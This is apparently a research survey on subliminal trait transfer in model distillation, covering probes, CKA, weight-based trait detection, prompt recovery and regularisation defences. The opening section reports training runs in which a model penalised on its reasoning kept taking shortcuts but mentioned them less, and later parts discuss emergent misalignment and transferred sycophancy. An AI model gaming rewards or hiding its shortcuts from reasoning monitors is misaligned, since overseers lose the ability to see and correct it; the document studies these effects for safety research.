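In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) disclosed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied directly to the model's reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model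 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, roughly fourfold, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. So most of the 61% drop in vocabulary probably came from the model describing its shortcuts less often or less bluntly, rather than concealing them completely.

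In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but not that it caused the rise in shortcuts, because the reward for solving the tasks may have encouraged shortcuts in either run.

The penalty made the model less likely to write about shortcuts, but evidently not less likely to take them. Any effect that the shared weights carried over to its actions was too small to outweigh the reward for a solution that passed.

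OpenAI had a similar accident with a milder outcome when automated graders could see the reasoning of some of its models during training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability, though the company can't rule out effects that are harder to measure and expects that enough such pressure would cause a loss. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. Differences in the strength and target of the pressure could explain why the two accidents had different outcomes. A grader that penalizes shortcuts may also penalize reasoning that admits to one, while a grader that checks for something else may ignore the admission.

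### Which explanations extend to these cases

Emergent misalignment depends mainly on what the examples mean. Readers can tell that the bad medical advice is bad, and training on quite different topics leads to similar behaviour. When Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a model on good medical advice, none of its 112 answers in a pilot were misaligned. The effect also appears in many model families, whereas a preference hidden in numbers seldom passes well from one family to another. Meaning isn't the only influence, since the effect is also sensitive to response length, but a hidden signal isn't needed to explain it.

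Training a model on medicine can affect its answers about politics because both use the same weights, but those weights don't determine what the model learns from the medical training. In the number experiment, shared weights both allow the transfer and determine what is learned, because the numbers are linked to cats only in a model with the right accidental connections.

The shared-start theorem doesn't extend to emergent misalignment, because there is no teacher whose movement could determine the sign of the side effect. The sign presumably comes from pretraining. In the pretraining texts, people who give reckless advice on one subject are probably more likely to be reckless or malicious on others. A change that makes one kind of bad advice more likely would then make other kinds more likely too. Head compatibility explains little here, since a single model is always compatible with itself.

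Of the explanations for subliminal transfer, the single-direction account applies best to the side effects of training a single model. Both subliminal preferences and emergent misalignment involve a shift in the residual stream that appears on unrelated prompts, and in both cases researchers have weakened the behaviour by intervening on that shift. For the spillover between answers and reasoning, the account is so far only an analogy.

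The log-linear theory is meant to cover both effects. Aden-Ali and colleagues treat insecure code and numbers generated by an owl-loving model as instances of one phenomenon, in which data that seem to be about one thing drastically change a model's behaviour in other areas. The theory could explain the difference between the effects by how strongly each example favours the behaviour. In the earlier calculation, examples with a component of 0.01 along the owl direction needed 10,000 repetitions to match the random remainder. With a component of 0.1, which seems more plausible for openly harmful advice, 100 would be enough. Finding the smallest dataset that produces each effect in the same model would test this explanation.

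Regularisation may separate the two effects more sharply. Feng and colleagues found that it strengthens subliminal transfer, and they contrast this with a result from Soligo and colleagues, in which a KL penalty towards the original model kept misalignment confined to the narrow task. The contrast could come from where the penalty applies. A penalty that keeps the model's answers on other topics close to the original directly prevents broad misalignment. A small adapter or a weight penalty only discourages large or complicated changes, and "give harmful advice" may well be a simpler change than "give harmful advice about medicine and nothing else". If so, a weight penalty should make emergent misalignment broader, and a KL penalty on questions about animals should stop a student from acquiring its teacher's preference for cats.

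## Measuring hidden changes with probes

Training can change a model in ways that its answers don't show. A student model's activations may shift towards the concept of cats while it still names the dog as its favourite animal, and a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may seem normal until somebody asks a question that reveals the change. A linear probe measures the change inside the network, so it can detect a trait that the test questions miss. It can also detect a change that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

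### Building a direction and measuring a shift

The usual procedure compares a student with its reference model and with a control student.

1. Collect inputs that show the trait and similar inputs that don't. Run the reference model on both sets and record its activations at one layer. The average for the first set minus the average for the second is the trait direction.
2. Run all three models on neutral inputs that have nothing to do with the trait.
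3. Subtract the reference model's average activation from the student's and measure how much of the difference lies along the trait direction. Do the same for the control student.
4. Repeat this for other layers, other training seeds and the directions of other traits.

In the first step, researchers can instead train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction. A classifier often separates the sets better because it can avoid directions in which the inputs vary for unrelated reasons, but the difference of means provides a natural unit, the distance between the two averages. Either way, the direction should come from the reference model, since a direction fitted to the student would already include the changes made by training.

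The two sets of images used to build a direction should differ only in the trait. For cats, Amjith and colleagues compared 60 photos of cats with 60 photos of ten other animals. For colours, they compared patches of one colour with patches of many colours. Comparing cat photos with colour patches would mostly have found the difference between photos and patches.

Their image shift measures how far a student has moved towards its teacher's trait $t$. Let $d_t$ be the trait direction at one layer, and let $\bar h_{\text{ref}}$ and $\bar h_S$ be the average activations of the reference model and the student on 160 unrelated pictures. Then

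$$\Delta_t = \frac{(\bar h_S - \bar h_{\text{ref}})\cdot d_t}{|d_t|^2}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that unrelated pictures had moved towards the trait by the distance between pictures of the trait and other pictures.

This measures how far the student moves along the trait direction, which is different from how closely its movement aligns with that direction. Suppose the trait direction is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the student's activations change by (0.3, 0.1). The inner product is 1.3, and dividing it by the squared length, 25, gives a shift of 5.2% of the distance. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.82, so the student has moved a short way in nearly the right direction. A change of (−1.444, 1.408) also gives a shift of 5.2%, but its cosine is only 0.13 because nearly all of the change is perpendicular to the trait direction.

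Real students resemble the second case more than the first. The animal and colour students had an average shift of 5.44%, but most of the average change at their text tokens was not along the image direction of their own trait. It had a cosine of only 0.077 with that direction, compared with 0.023 for students of related traits.

High alignment can also mislead. The same changes had a cosine of 0.63 with the shift caused by the teacher's system prompt, but the six teachers' prompts all caused nearly the same shift, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 between them. After the researchers subtracted the average over the related traits, the cosine was 0.31 with the student's own teacher and −0.15 with the others. The 0.31 is better evidence of a specific trait than the 0.63, although it is smaller.

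Training on numbers alone doesn't produce the shift of about 5%, since students of a teacher without a trait shifted by −0.08% on average. The teachers, which were the reference model with a system prompt, shifted by 13% to 63% on average, depending on the kind of trait. Students acquired about one eighth to one half of their teacher's shift.

Amjith and colleagues averaged the shift over nine layers that they had chosen using an earlier set of students. Choosing the layers beforehand matters because anyone who tries 36 layers and reports the best one will find some shift by luck. Sixty of the neutral pictures were photos of other animals that had also helped define the animal directions. When the researchers excluded these photos, the average shift was 4.97%, so the overlap explains little of the shift.

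An effect may be detectable only with enough seeds. In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that liminal training lowered the students' average accuracy from 55.28% to 48.97%. Over 100 seeds, that gap is more than four standard errors. With five independent runs and the same spread, the standard error would be about 6.4 points, roughly the size of the gap.

### Comparing whole representations

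A trait direction is available only to someone who knows which trait to look for. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two representations without one. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it as a similarity measure for neural networks. Both networks process the same inputs, and the results go into tables $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average, one computes

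$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If each network has only one unit, this is the squared correlation between the two units.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) explains that CKA stays the same when one representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled. This is useful because two networks can store the same information in different units. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), CKA can identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts, where several other measures fail.

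The same properties make CKA a poor detector of subliminal transfer. Subtracting the average activations removes any vector that a student adds on every input. If that vector is the only difference between the student and its reference model at a given layer, their CKA there is exactly 1. But Blank and colleagues attribute most of a transferred preference to such a constant vector.

CKA ignores rotations, which causes a different problem in the digit network. Suppose one unit of the teacher's last layer responds to 0s and another to 1s, and the student has the two units swapped. CKA between the two layers is 1, but the student's class head still maps the first unit to 0, so the student misclassifies every 0 and 1.

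In the digit experiment, Chauhan measured a CKA of about 0.96 when the teachers shared a random start and 0.89 when the student learned from teachers with different starts. That small drop came with a 56% fall in accuracy. Chauhan proposes that transfer is likely above 0.95 and unlikely below 0.90, but three conditions are too few to set thresholds, and the swapped units show that no CKA value guarantees that the class head works.

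CKA values have no intuitive meaning, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how researchers took two identical representations and reduced their CKA almost to zero by moving a single data point in one of them, while the classes remained just as easy to separate. CKA can show that two networks are broadly alike or that something large has changed, but a claim about one trait needs a more specific measure.

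### Frozen heads, probabilities and answers

In the digit network, the accuracy of the untrained class head is a direct measure of what the student has learned. It doesn't require choosing a layer or fitting a probe, and an untrained student scores close to 10%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A new linear probe on the student's activations would be less informative, since it scores well even on random layers. But the class head can miss knowledge in the hidden layers. When Brockers and colleagues gave the student a new random class head, its accuracy stayed at chance regardless of what those layers had learned.

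Language models have no separate head to test, so researchers measure the probability of the trait's name or count sampled answers. Feng and colleagues used three measures. They asked the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 20 times each. They counted how often the target animal appeared in replies to everyday requests, such as one for a short story. They also gave the student unfinished sentences, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measured the probability that the next token was the animal. This probability needs no sampling and starts to rise before the sampled answers change.

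Sampled answers are most likely to miss a rise in probability when the answer is rare. In Amjith and colleagues' tests, the log-probability of the trait's name rose by 3.87 nats on average with rank-8 LoRA. A rise of that size multiplies a probability by about 48. If the student gave that name in 1 of 100 answers before training, it would now give it in nearly half. If it started at 1 in 10,000, it would reach about 0.5%, and a test with 100 answers would more likely than not miss it. The test could then show strong transfer in the first case and none in the second, even though the log-probability rose by the same amount in both.

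The choice of measure may also affect the dispute over LoRA. The average gain in log-probability fell only from 3.87 to 3.42 nats between rank 8 and rank 256, whereas Nief and colleagues found that sampled answers dropped steeply at high ranks. The two groups used different models and amounts of data, so the measure is only one possible reason for the difference.

Log-probabilities and ratios can also make small changes look large. Chauhan tested how much a prompt about an animal changed the probability of a linked number. Across 56 animals, the ratio ranged from 0.1 for dogs to 3,363 for hamsters. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold increase that hardly anybody would notice, while a rise from 10% to 60% is only sixfold. Chauhan rightly recommends reporting absolute changes alongside ratios. Chauhan's claim that rare tokens account for 78% of the variation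 can't be right, because the full five-factor regression explains only 73%. The figure is probably a misreading of the coefficient for token frequency, −0.783.

When asked for a favourite, students of teachers that hated owls or crimson gave the trait's name 1.6 to 3.7 nats more log-probability than the reference model did, but they almost never named it in sampled answers. They had acquired the topic without acquiring a liking for it, so a higher probability for "crimson" doesn't necessarily mean that a student prefers crimson.

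### How a test can miss the trait

One-word questions can miss a preference that shows in a student's stories, and changing the system prompt can hide most of that preference. Changing the prompt can also hide it from a probe. If the student's weights add the signal only when the model reads the word "Qwen", its activations on neutral inputs without that word will look normal. Researchers should therefore run the probe on neutral inputs twice, once with the system prompt used in training and once with a different one. The difference between the two results would show how much the change depends on the prompt.

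Testing only the teacher's exact trait is also risky. Zhao and Zhong found that the effect on that trait varied a lot between teachers, while the effects on clusters of related traits were more consistent. A damaged student may write broken text that repeats an animal's name or never names one, so the test can overstate or understate the trait. Feng and colleagues therefore kept only learning rates at which at least 90% of the answers from a student trained on numbers were prose.

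Training data may carry a trait even if the student doesn't show it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that searching for a prompt that explains the data usually recovered one naming the teacher's animal, even when the data barely changed the students' behaviour.

### What a probe's success means

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its vector. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might always have label 17. A probe can solve that task only by memorising which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the difference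 between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the hidden-layer probe could have memorised most of its answers. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

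Others accepted the need for controls but doubted this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity ranked probes misleadingly. A method that used the language model itself as the probe looked the least selective because it reached 74.48% on the random labels, although a different test had suggested the opposite. The control is valid only if success on random labels is entirely due to the probe, and here the representations may have helped. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest code for the labels given the activations, and finds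 that this measure requires less tuning of the probe.

A good control tests for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied whether copying activations from a model's written reasoning into another run would help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well at predicting which ones helped from their position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls.

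The likely shortcut for a probe on a subliminal student is to detect the general effect of training on number lists instead of the trait. Comparing the student with the control student accounts for most of this effect. The student may also have moved so much in every direction that it has moved along the probe's direction too. Comparing the probe with directions built from the same pictures with shuffled labels would check for this.

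Even perfect selectivity wouldn't show that the network uses the probed property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But suppose a unit is 1 for pictures of cats and 0 for all others, and every later layer multiplies its output by zero. A probe could identify cat pictures perfectly from that unit, even though deleting it wouldn't change the network's output.

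### Changing the direction

Adding or removing the direction is a stronger test because it shows whether the behaviour changes. Blank and colleagues did this for preferences in text, and Amjith and colleagues did it for questions about pictures. In one of the picture tests, a photo of one animal gradually faded into a photo of another, and students tended to name their teacher's animal a few frames early. Subtracting each animal student's average change from its activations at the picture's tokens removed 40% of this bias. Subtracting a random vector of the same length removed 10%, so not all of the 40% is specific to the student's change. Adding the change to the reference model produced 56% of the bias.

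Such tests need a vector measured on the student. Adding a ready-made cat direction to the reference model may well make it talk about cats, but this shows only that the direction can steer the model, not that the student acquired it. When testing removal, restoring the student's component along the vector to its value in the reference model is safer than deleting it.

A shift in a student model's activations is not enough to show that it has acquired a trait. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, student models learned their teachers' random steering vectors but showed no recognisable trait. A probe for the right vector would still give a clear positive result for these students.

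The colour students are the second example. In one comparison, their picture activations had shifted by 5.9% on average, against 5.0% for the animal students, yet only the animals appeared more often in generated pictures. On prompts such as "A rose.", in pictures that already contained the student's colour, its share of the pixels rose from 43.8% with the reference model to 47.6%. Students of the other two colours raised it to 47.8%, so the rise was not specific to the student's colour, though it would have looked like transfer if the students had been compared only with the reference model.

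Some colour students did show their trait outside the picture test, since students of the crimson-loving teacher usually named crimson when asked for a favourite colour. For them, the probe correctly detected a trait that the picture test missed. With a random vector, however, more tests of behaviour would probably find nothing.

### Probes that stop fitting

These measurements assume that a direction from the reference model still represents the same thing in the student. Fine-tuning may rotate the representation, in which case the old direction would capture something else, or only part of the trait.

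Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this by training a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models. He then applied each probe unchanged to a chat version of the model and to a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from harmless to harmful requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes still worked about as well. Their AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set. In the distilled models, the direction for harm had rotated about as much as 38 directions for unrelated properties, so rotation alone doesn't show that training affected a particular property.

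AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if fine-tuning adds the same amount to every score, even though a fixed threshold would then flag more requests. For a subliminal student, that constant amount is what needs to be measured. A stable AUC shows that the old direction still separates the trait from its alternatives, and the average score on neutral inputs then shows how far the student has moved.

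Tsatsos also found that the probes flagged 29–42% of requests that sounded harmful but were harmless, so a direction can track something broader than its label. The wording of the inputs can't explain a difference between a student and its control, because both models read the same text, but a direction labeled "cat" might still track small furry animals in general.

Probes sometimes fail after a model is adapted. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), probes trained on a model with its original prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 in that setting, where 1 is a perfect score. After the researchers adapted the model with learned prompts, the same probes scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Padding of the same length degraded the probes in a similar way, so the drop does not by itself show that the adaptation reorganised the representation. A failed probe is a reason to look for such simple causes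 before claiming that a concept has moved.

The remedy is to test the probe before relying on it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tested probes meant to read a model's beliefs. On datasets left out of training, the probes had an AUC of 0.947 in one model and 0.966 in another before the researchers applied them to fine-tuned versions. For a cat student, researchers would also check that the old direction still separates cat photos from other animal photos in the student. If it doesn't, they can build a new direction on the student and report the shift along both.

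### When to say that a trait has transferred

A trait is a behaviour, preference or ability, so evidence of transfer has to start with behaviour. The student should show the trait more than control students do, over several seeds, on varied questions and under the prompt used in training. A rise in log-probability can count as evidence if the absolute change is also reported. If the claim is that a particular trait transferred, the student should also show it more than students of teachers with related traits do. If the claim is that the trait is a preference, the student should show it more than students of a teacher that hates the same thing. Probes and interventions then help explain the result.

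| Activations shift more than in controls | Behaviour changes more than in controls | Undoing the shift reduces the behaviour | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | – | The representation has moved, but no trait has appeared |
| No | Yes | – | The trait has transferred in a form the probe misses |
| Yes | Yes | No | The trait has transferred, and the shift may be a by-product |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The trait has transferred, at least partly through this direction |

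The case in the second row is a real possibility for abilities. For a student to tell a 3 from an 8, its activations have to change differently for the two digits, and averaging over neutral inputs may cancel most of these changes. Even for animal preferences, the constant part made up only 44% of the total squared change in activations across the 160 pictures. So a probe for an ability should compare the change on different inputs instead of averaging over them.

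The preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B comes closest to the last row. The student that Li and colleagues trained named the cat far more often than its control did, and Blank and colleagues removed more than half of the trait by undoing the shift. But no one has trained Qwen2.5-7B students from a cat-hating teacher for comparison. In the related model Qwen3-VL, such students named the cat almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher. Without that comparison, the evidence shows that the Qwen2.5-7B student became much more likely to name cats, but only suggests that it came to prefer them.

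## Finding an unknown trait and preventing its transfer

A probe for cats is useful only to someone who already suspects that the trait involves cats. A developer who trains a model on the outputs of another company's model usually doesn't suspect any specific trait, and nobody can test for every possible one. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of unknown traits in the student's weights and in the training data, and for training methods that block a trait without identifying it.

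### Reading the trait from the weights

Amjith and colleagues look for an unknown trait in the student's weight change, without running the student or seeing its training data. Their method, the weight lens, uses the LoRA updates $\Delta W_m$ to the weight matrices that write to the residual stream.

1. Place a candidate word at the end of four short phrases, such as "This is a cat", and average the reference model's activations at the word's last token.
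2. Subtract the average for the other candidates and scale the result to length 1. This gives the word direction $\hat\tau_w$.
3. Measure how much of each update's output lies along that direction, and add up the squares:

$$s(w) = \sum_m \big\|\hat\tau_w^\top \Delta W_m\big\|^2.$$

4. Rank all the candidates by this score.

Suppose there is only one update, its input side has length 1, and it always writes a multiple of (6, 8). If the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and that for "owl" is (0, 1), their scores are 6² = 36 and 8² = 64, so "owl" ranks first. Squaring discards the sign, so an update that pushes activations away from a word scores as high as one that pushes them towards it.

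The researchers ranked 12,688 English words for each of 30 students, whose teachers favoured one of three animals or three colours. The trait ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. In the other six cases, "kitten" ranked ahead of "cat" for the five cat students and "turquoise" ahead of "teal" for one teal student. When 30 possible answers were ranked by the students' own log-probabilities, the trait came first for at most 17 students, compared with 25 for the lens.

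Some word ranks first even for a student without a trait, so Amjith and colleagues compared each word's score with its usual score in ten control students. The largest deviation perfectly separated 54 students with a trait from the controls. But this check requires control students trained in the same way on clean data, and a developer who distrusts the only available teacher may not have such controls.

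The lens also did much worse when the teacher hated something. The hated thing missed the top ten for all 19 students of such teachers, with a median rank of 1,033, because words such as "coward" and "stressful" scored higher. A revised version, which repeatedly removed the direction of the top word and ranked the rest again, found the hated thing within 20 words for 10 of the 19. This weakness matters because a harmful trait may well be an aversion. A skill such as letter counting might not match any single word.

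### Comparing students trained on different tasks

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) present STIFLE, a method that compares several students of the same teacher. They expect the trait to change every student's weights in nearly the same way, whatever the task, while the skills the students learn differ.

1. Have the teacher write datasets for $m$ different tasks.
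2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the reference model on each dataset and record its weight change $\Delta_j$.
3. Compute the average change $\bar\Delta$ and the scatter matrix, which measures how much the students disagree in each direction:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m (\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^\top.$$

4. Compute $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$ and scale it to length 1. This is the candidate trait direction $\hat u$.
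5. Vary how much of this direction a student contains, and read its answers.

Suppose three students move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 2, 8 and 2 along a skill direction. The average change is 1 along the trait and 4 along the skill, so it points mostly in the skill direction. Dividing each average by its variance (about 0.0067 and 8) gives 150 and 0.5, which points almost entirely in the trait direction.

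Egan and colleagues prove that this works if the trait is much more consistent across datasets than any shared skill and doesn't rise and fall with the skills. However, the method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no trait. Any nine students with linearly independent weight changes agree exactly along at least one direction. The proof avoids this problem by working only within the space of the trait and the shared skills, but nobody can identify that space in advance. The direction is therefore only a candidate until someone tests its effect on behaviour. Running STIFLE on nine datasets from a neutral teacher would show how often it produces a convincing trait by chance.

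To test the method, the researchers needed a preference to pass through many tasks. They used number lists and computer code as before, and added eight tasks that had not been used to pass on animal preferences:

- continuing lists of colours, people's names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals
- written reasoning on school mathematics problems
- written reasoning on common-sense questions
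- summaries of news stories.

The preferences transferred in all eight tasks, though unevenly. In the summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes not at all. The outputs of some tasks also contained readable hints of the preference. A language model used as a filter rejected more than three quarters of the name lists from the teacher trained to prefer lions, and Lionel and Leo were among the names it rejected most often. Any hints the filter missed would make the transfer easier to explain, but they wouldn't prevent STIFLE from finding the preference.

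For each test, Egan and colleagues computed $\hat u$ from nine students and applied it to a tenth, trained on the remaining task. They replaced that student's weight change $\Delta$ with

$$\Delta - \alpha\,\langle\Delta,\hat u\rangle\,\hat u.$$

In every case, some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the preference with almost no loss of task performance. However, for the list tasks, performance measured only whether the lists were in the required format. Accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions is a stronger test of whether removing the preference reduces performance. The researchers did not measure performance on code.

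Larger values help identify the trait. Between about 1 and 5, the preference returned and task performance fell sharply. Between about 5 and 8, students named the animal even in reply to unrelated questions, so a developer could notice the trait without knowing what to ask. The animal's return is odd because values above 1 reverse the student's movement along $\hat u$. A likely reason is that the method treats the entries of LoRA's two tables, $A$ and $B$, as one long vector, and reversing the sign of both tables leaves their product unchanged.

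STIFLE has been tested only on animal preferences, in one model with rank-8 LoRA. All ten tasks used the same system prompt for a given animal, which makes the trait more likely to be consistent across tasks, as the method assumes. A backdoor that affects only some tasks would be a harder test. The method also needs several datasets from the same teacher and a fine-tuning run for each.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt from the data

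If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, a developer can search for that prompt before training any student. Suppose the reference model wrote the data under an unknown prompt $s^*$. Its expected loss on the data under any other prompt $s$ is

$$\mathcal L(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb E_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

The KL divergence is zero when $s = s^*$, so no other prompt predicts the data better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* turns this into a search method called SALVE.

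The method begins with a soft prompt, a set of 128 trainable vectors that replace the system prompt and need not correspond to words. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the frozen model predicts the teacher's numbers well. The researchers then ask the model to state its system prompt. Because its replies are unreliable, they build the text one sentence at a time, test each version as a real system prompt, and keep the four versions with the lowest loss.

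Of 20 prompts recovered from number lists generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 18 mentioned the teacher's animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When used as system prompts, the recovered prompts made the model name the animal in 88% of its answers, compared with 98% for the original prompts. None of seven standard prompt-optimisation methods produced a prompt that mentioned the animal.

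A prompt can have a low loss without being informative. One standard method reached an average loss of 0.452 per token with gibberish, compared with 0.410 for the original prompts, 0.437 for SALVE's and 0.516 for Qwen's default prompt. SALVE's prompts are readable because it uses only sentences that the model produces, but this also means they can contain things the model made up.

The researchers also tested SALVE on flattery and malice, as well as animals. They selected preference pairs that favoured one of these two traits and ran the search with five student models. For almost all of them, at least one of three searches returned a prompt from which another language model could identify the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always gave generic prompts. SALVE should be less useful for abilities that no prompt can produce, such as the random function in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

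SALVE found animal preferences even in data that barely affected Llama students. But when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the students' system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors, those students acquired the preferences too.

### Predicting a trait before training

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of predicting, before training, which traits a dataset will pass on to a model. According to Egan and colleagues, the method looks for subliminal signals in a model's average representation of the whole dataset. Such an average seems well suited to detecting a preference that acts like a constant vector, but less suited to detecting a skill, whose effects vary from one input to another.

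In the digit network, coverage predicts transfer well, but Madl found that in language models it can be low even when a trait transfers. He trained a Pythia-410M teacher to favour one word, then trained one student from the same model and another from a separately pretrained version. Coverage was 0.29 for the first student and 0.07 for the second, yet the second acquired the preference slightly more strongly. In each of eight such comparisons, the student with a different starting model acquired the preference at least as strongly as the other student. Madl concludes that no screen has yet been validated for a naturally occurring form of transfer.

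### Keeping the student near its starting point

Liminal training tries to prevent transfer without identifying the trait. It adds a penalty for moving the student's output probabilities away from the reference model's:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{data}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first pass through the data, then falls steadily to 0 by the end of training. In *Liminal Training*, Yanagisawa, Khan and colleagues (2025) made the penalty strongest early because two small Qwen2.5 models acquired traits in a sharp spike within the first 10 to 20 steps. They report that the penalty prevented this.

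In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some students learned from number lists and others from worked solutions to mathematics problems. In a separate test, a teacher wrote its solutions in French, and the researchers checked whether a student would answer English questions in French.

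| Training data and measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists: rise in the animal's probability (points) | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Mathematics: rise in the animal's probability (points) | 3.32 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics: gain in accuracy (points) | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| French solutions: answers in French (%) | 74.6 | 5.5 |
| French solutions: mathematics accuracy (%) | 59.1 | 51.8 |

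Before training, the student in the French test already scored 5.5% on the measure of French answers, and its mathematics accuracy was 29.3%. Liminal training therefore blocked the habit but also reduced the improvement in mathematics by about a quarter. In the animal tests, the accuracy gains were only slightly smaller on average, but Llama 3 8B gained 27.5 points instead of 34.8.

The timing of the penalty also mattered. Applying it only in the first pass gave a French rate of 7.3% and mathematics accuracy of 56.4%, compared with 39.1% and 42.0% when it was applied only in the last pass. The alternatives to the penalty were tested only on animal preferences. Stopping training early didn't prevent these preferences from transferring, and freezing layers reduced the transfer only partly. Rewording the prompts also failed in many cases, although Schrodi and colleagues had found that it mostly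 suppressed transfer.

The trait figures in the table are averages over the whole of training, because preferences often spiked and then fell. A method that only delayed a trait would also lower these averages. Kitkana and Arora found such a delay in the digit network, where liminal training lowered the students' final accuracy only from 55.28% to 48.97%. The penalty weakened the alignment between the distillation and digit gradients during the first pass but didn't remove it. The students kept improving at digits, and did so faster as the penalty faded. Gradient projection removes the aligned part, but it requires labelled examples of the trait.

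A calculation supports this explanation. If one ignores the temperature used in the penalty, the combined loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are

$$p_{\text{student}} = \frac{p_{\text{teacher}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}}{1+\lambda}.$$

If the reference model gives the next number a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 14%, the student's target is 12% while $\lambda$ is 1 and 14% once $\lambda$ reaches 0. The penalty halves the teacher's signal at first, but the full signal returns when the penalty is removed, so this calculation can't explain why language models seem to resist the trait for longer. Training them on more new lists after the penalty is gone would show whether the protection lasts.

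This calculation also helps reconcile liminal training with Feng and colleagues' finding that weight penalties strengthen transfer. A weight penalty makes the lists harder to memorise but doesn't change the student's target, whereas the liminal penalty moves that target back towards the reference model.

There is no evidence yet on whether the penalty stops harmful traits from transferring. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to study misalignment but couldn't reliably make it transfer in their models even without the penalty.

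### What checking the data can miss

Removing every mention of a trait prevents its transfer only if those mentions are what transmit it. When Madl repeated his single-word experiment with ten brand names, students still gave a brand excluded from their loss an average probability of 0.40, because related words transmitted the preference. Comparing the trained student with its reference model could reveal the unusually likely brand name, and editing that name's row in the output head would remove most of the preference.

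Madl found no comparable way to detect or block the transfer of sycophancy. He trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims and measured how much more its agreement rose on false claims than on true ones. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect when he excluded words of agreement and correction from the loss. Excluding similar words as well reduced this only to 59%, whereas the same step almost eliminated the transfer of a single-word preference. The sycophancy depended mainly on the internal layers, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it in either of two model families. However, the training prompts still contained factual claims, so this isn't transfer through unrelated data.

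He argues more broadly that an audit can work only if it examines the part of the model or data through which the trait passes. For example, a scan for unusually likely words can detect a student model's favourite brand but miss sycophancy.

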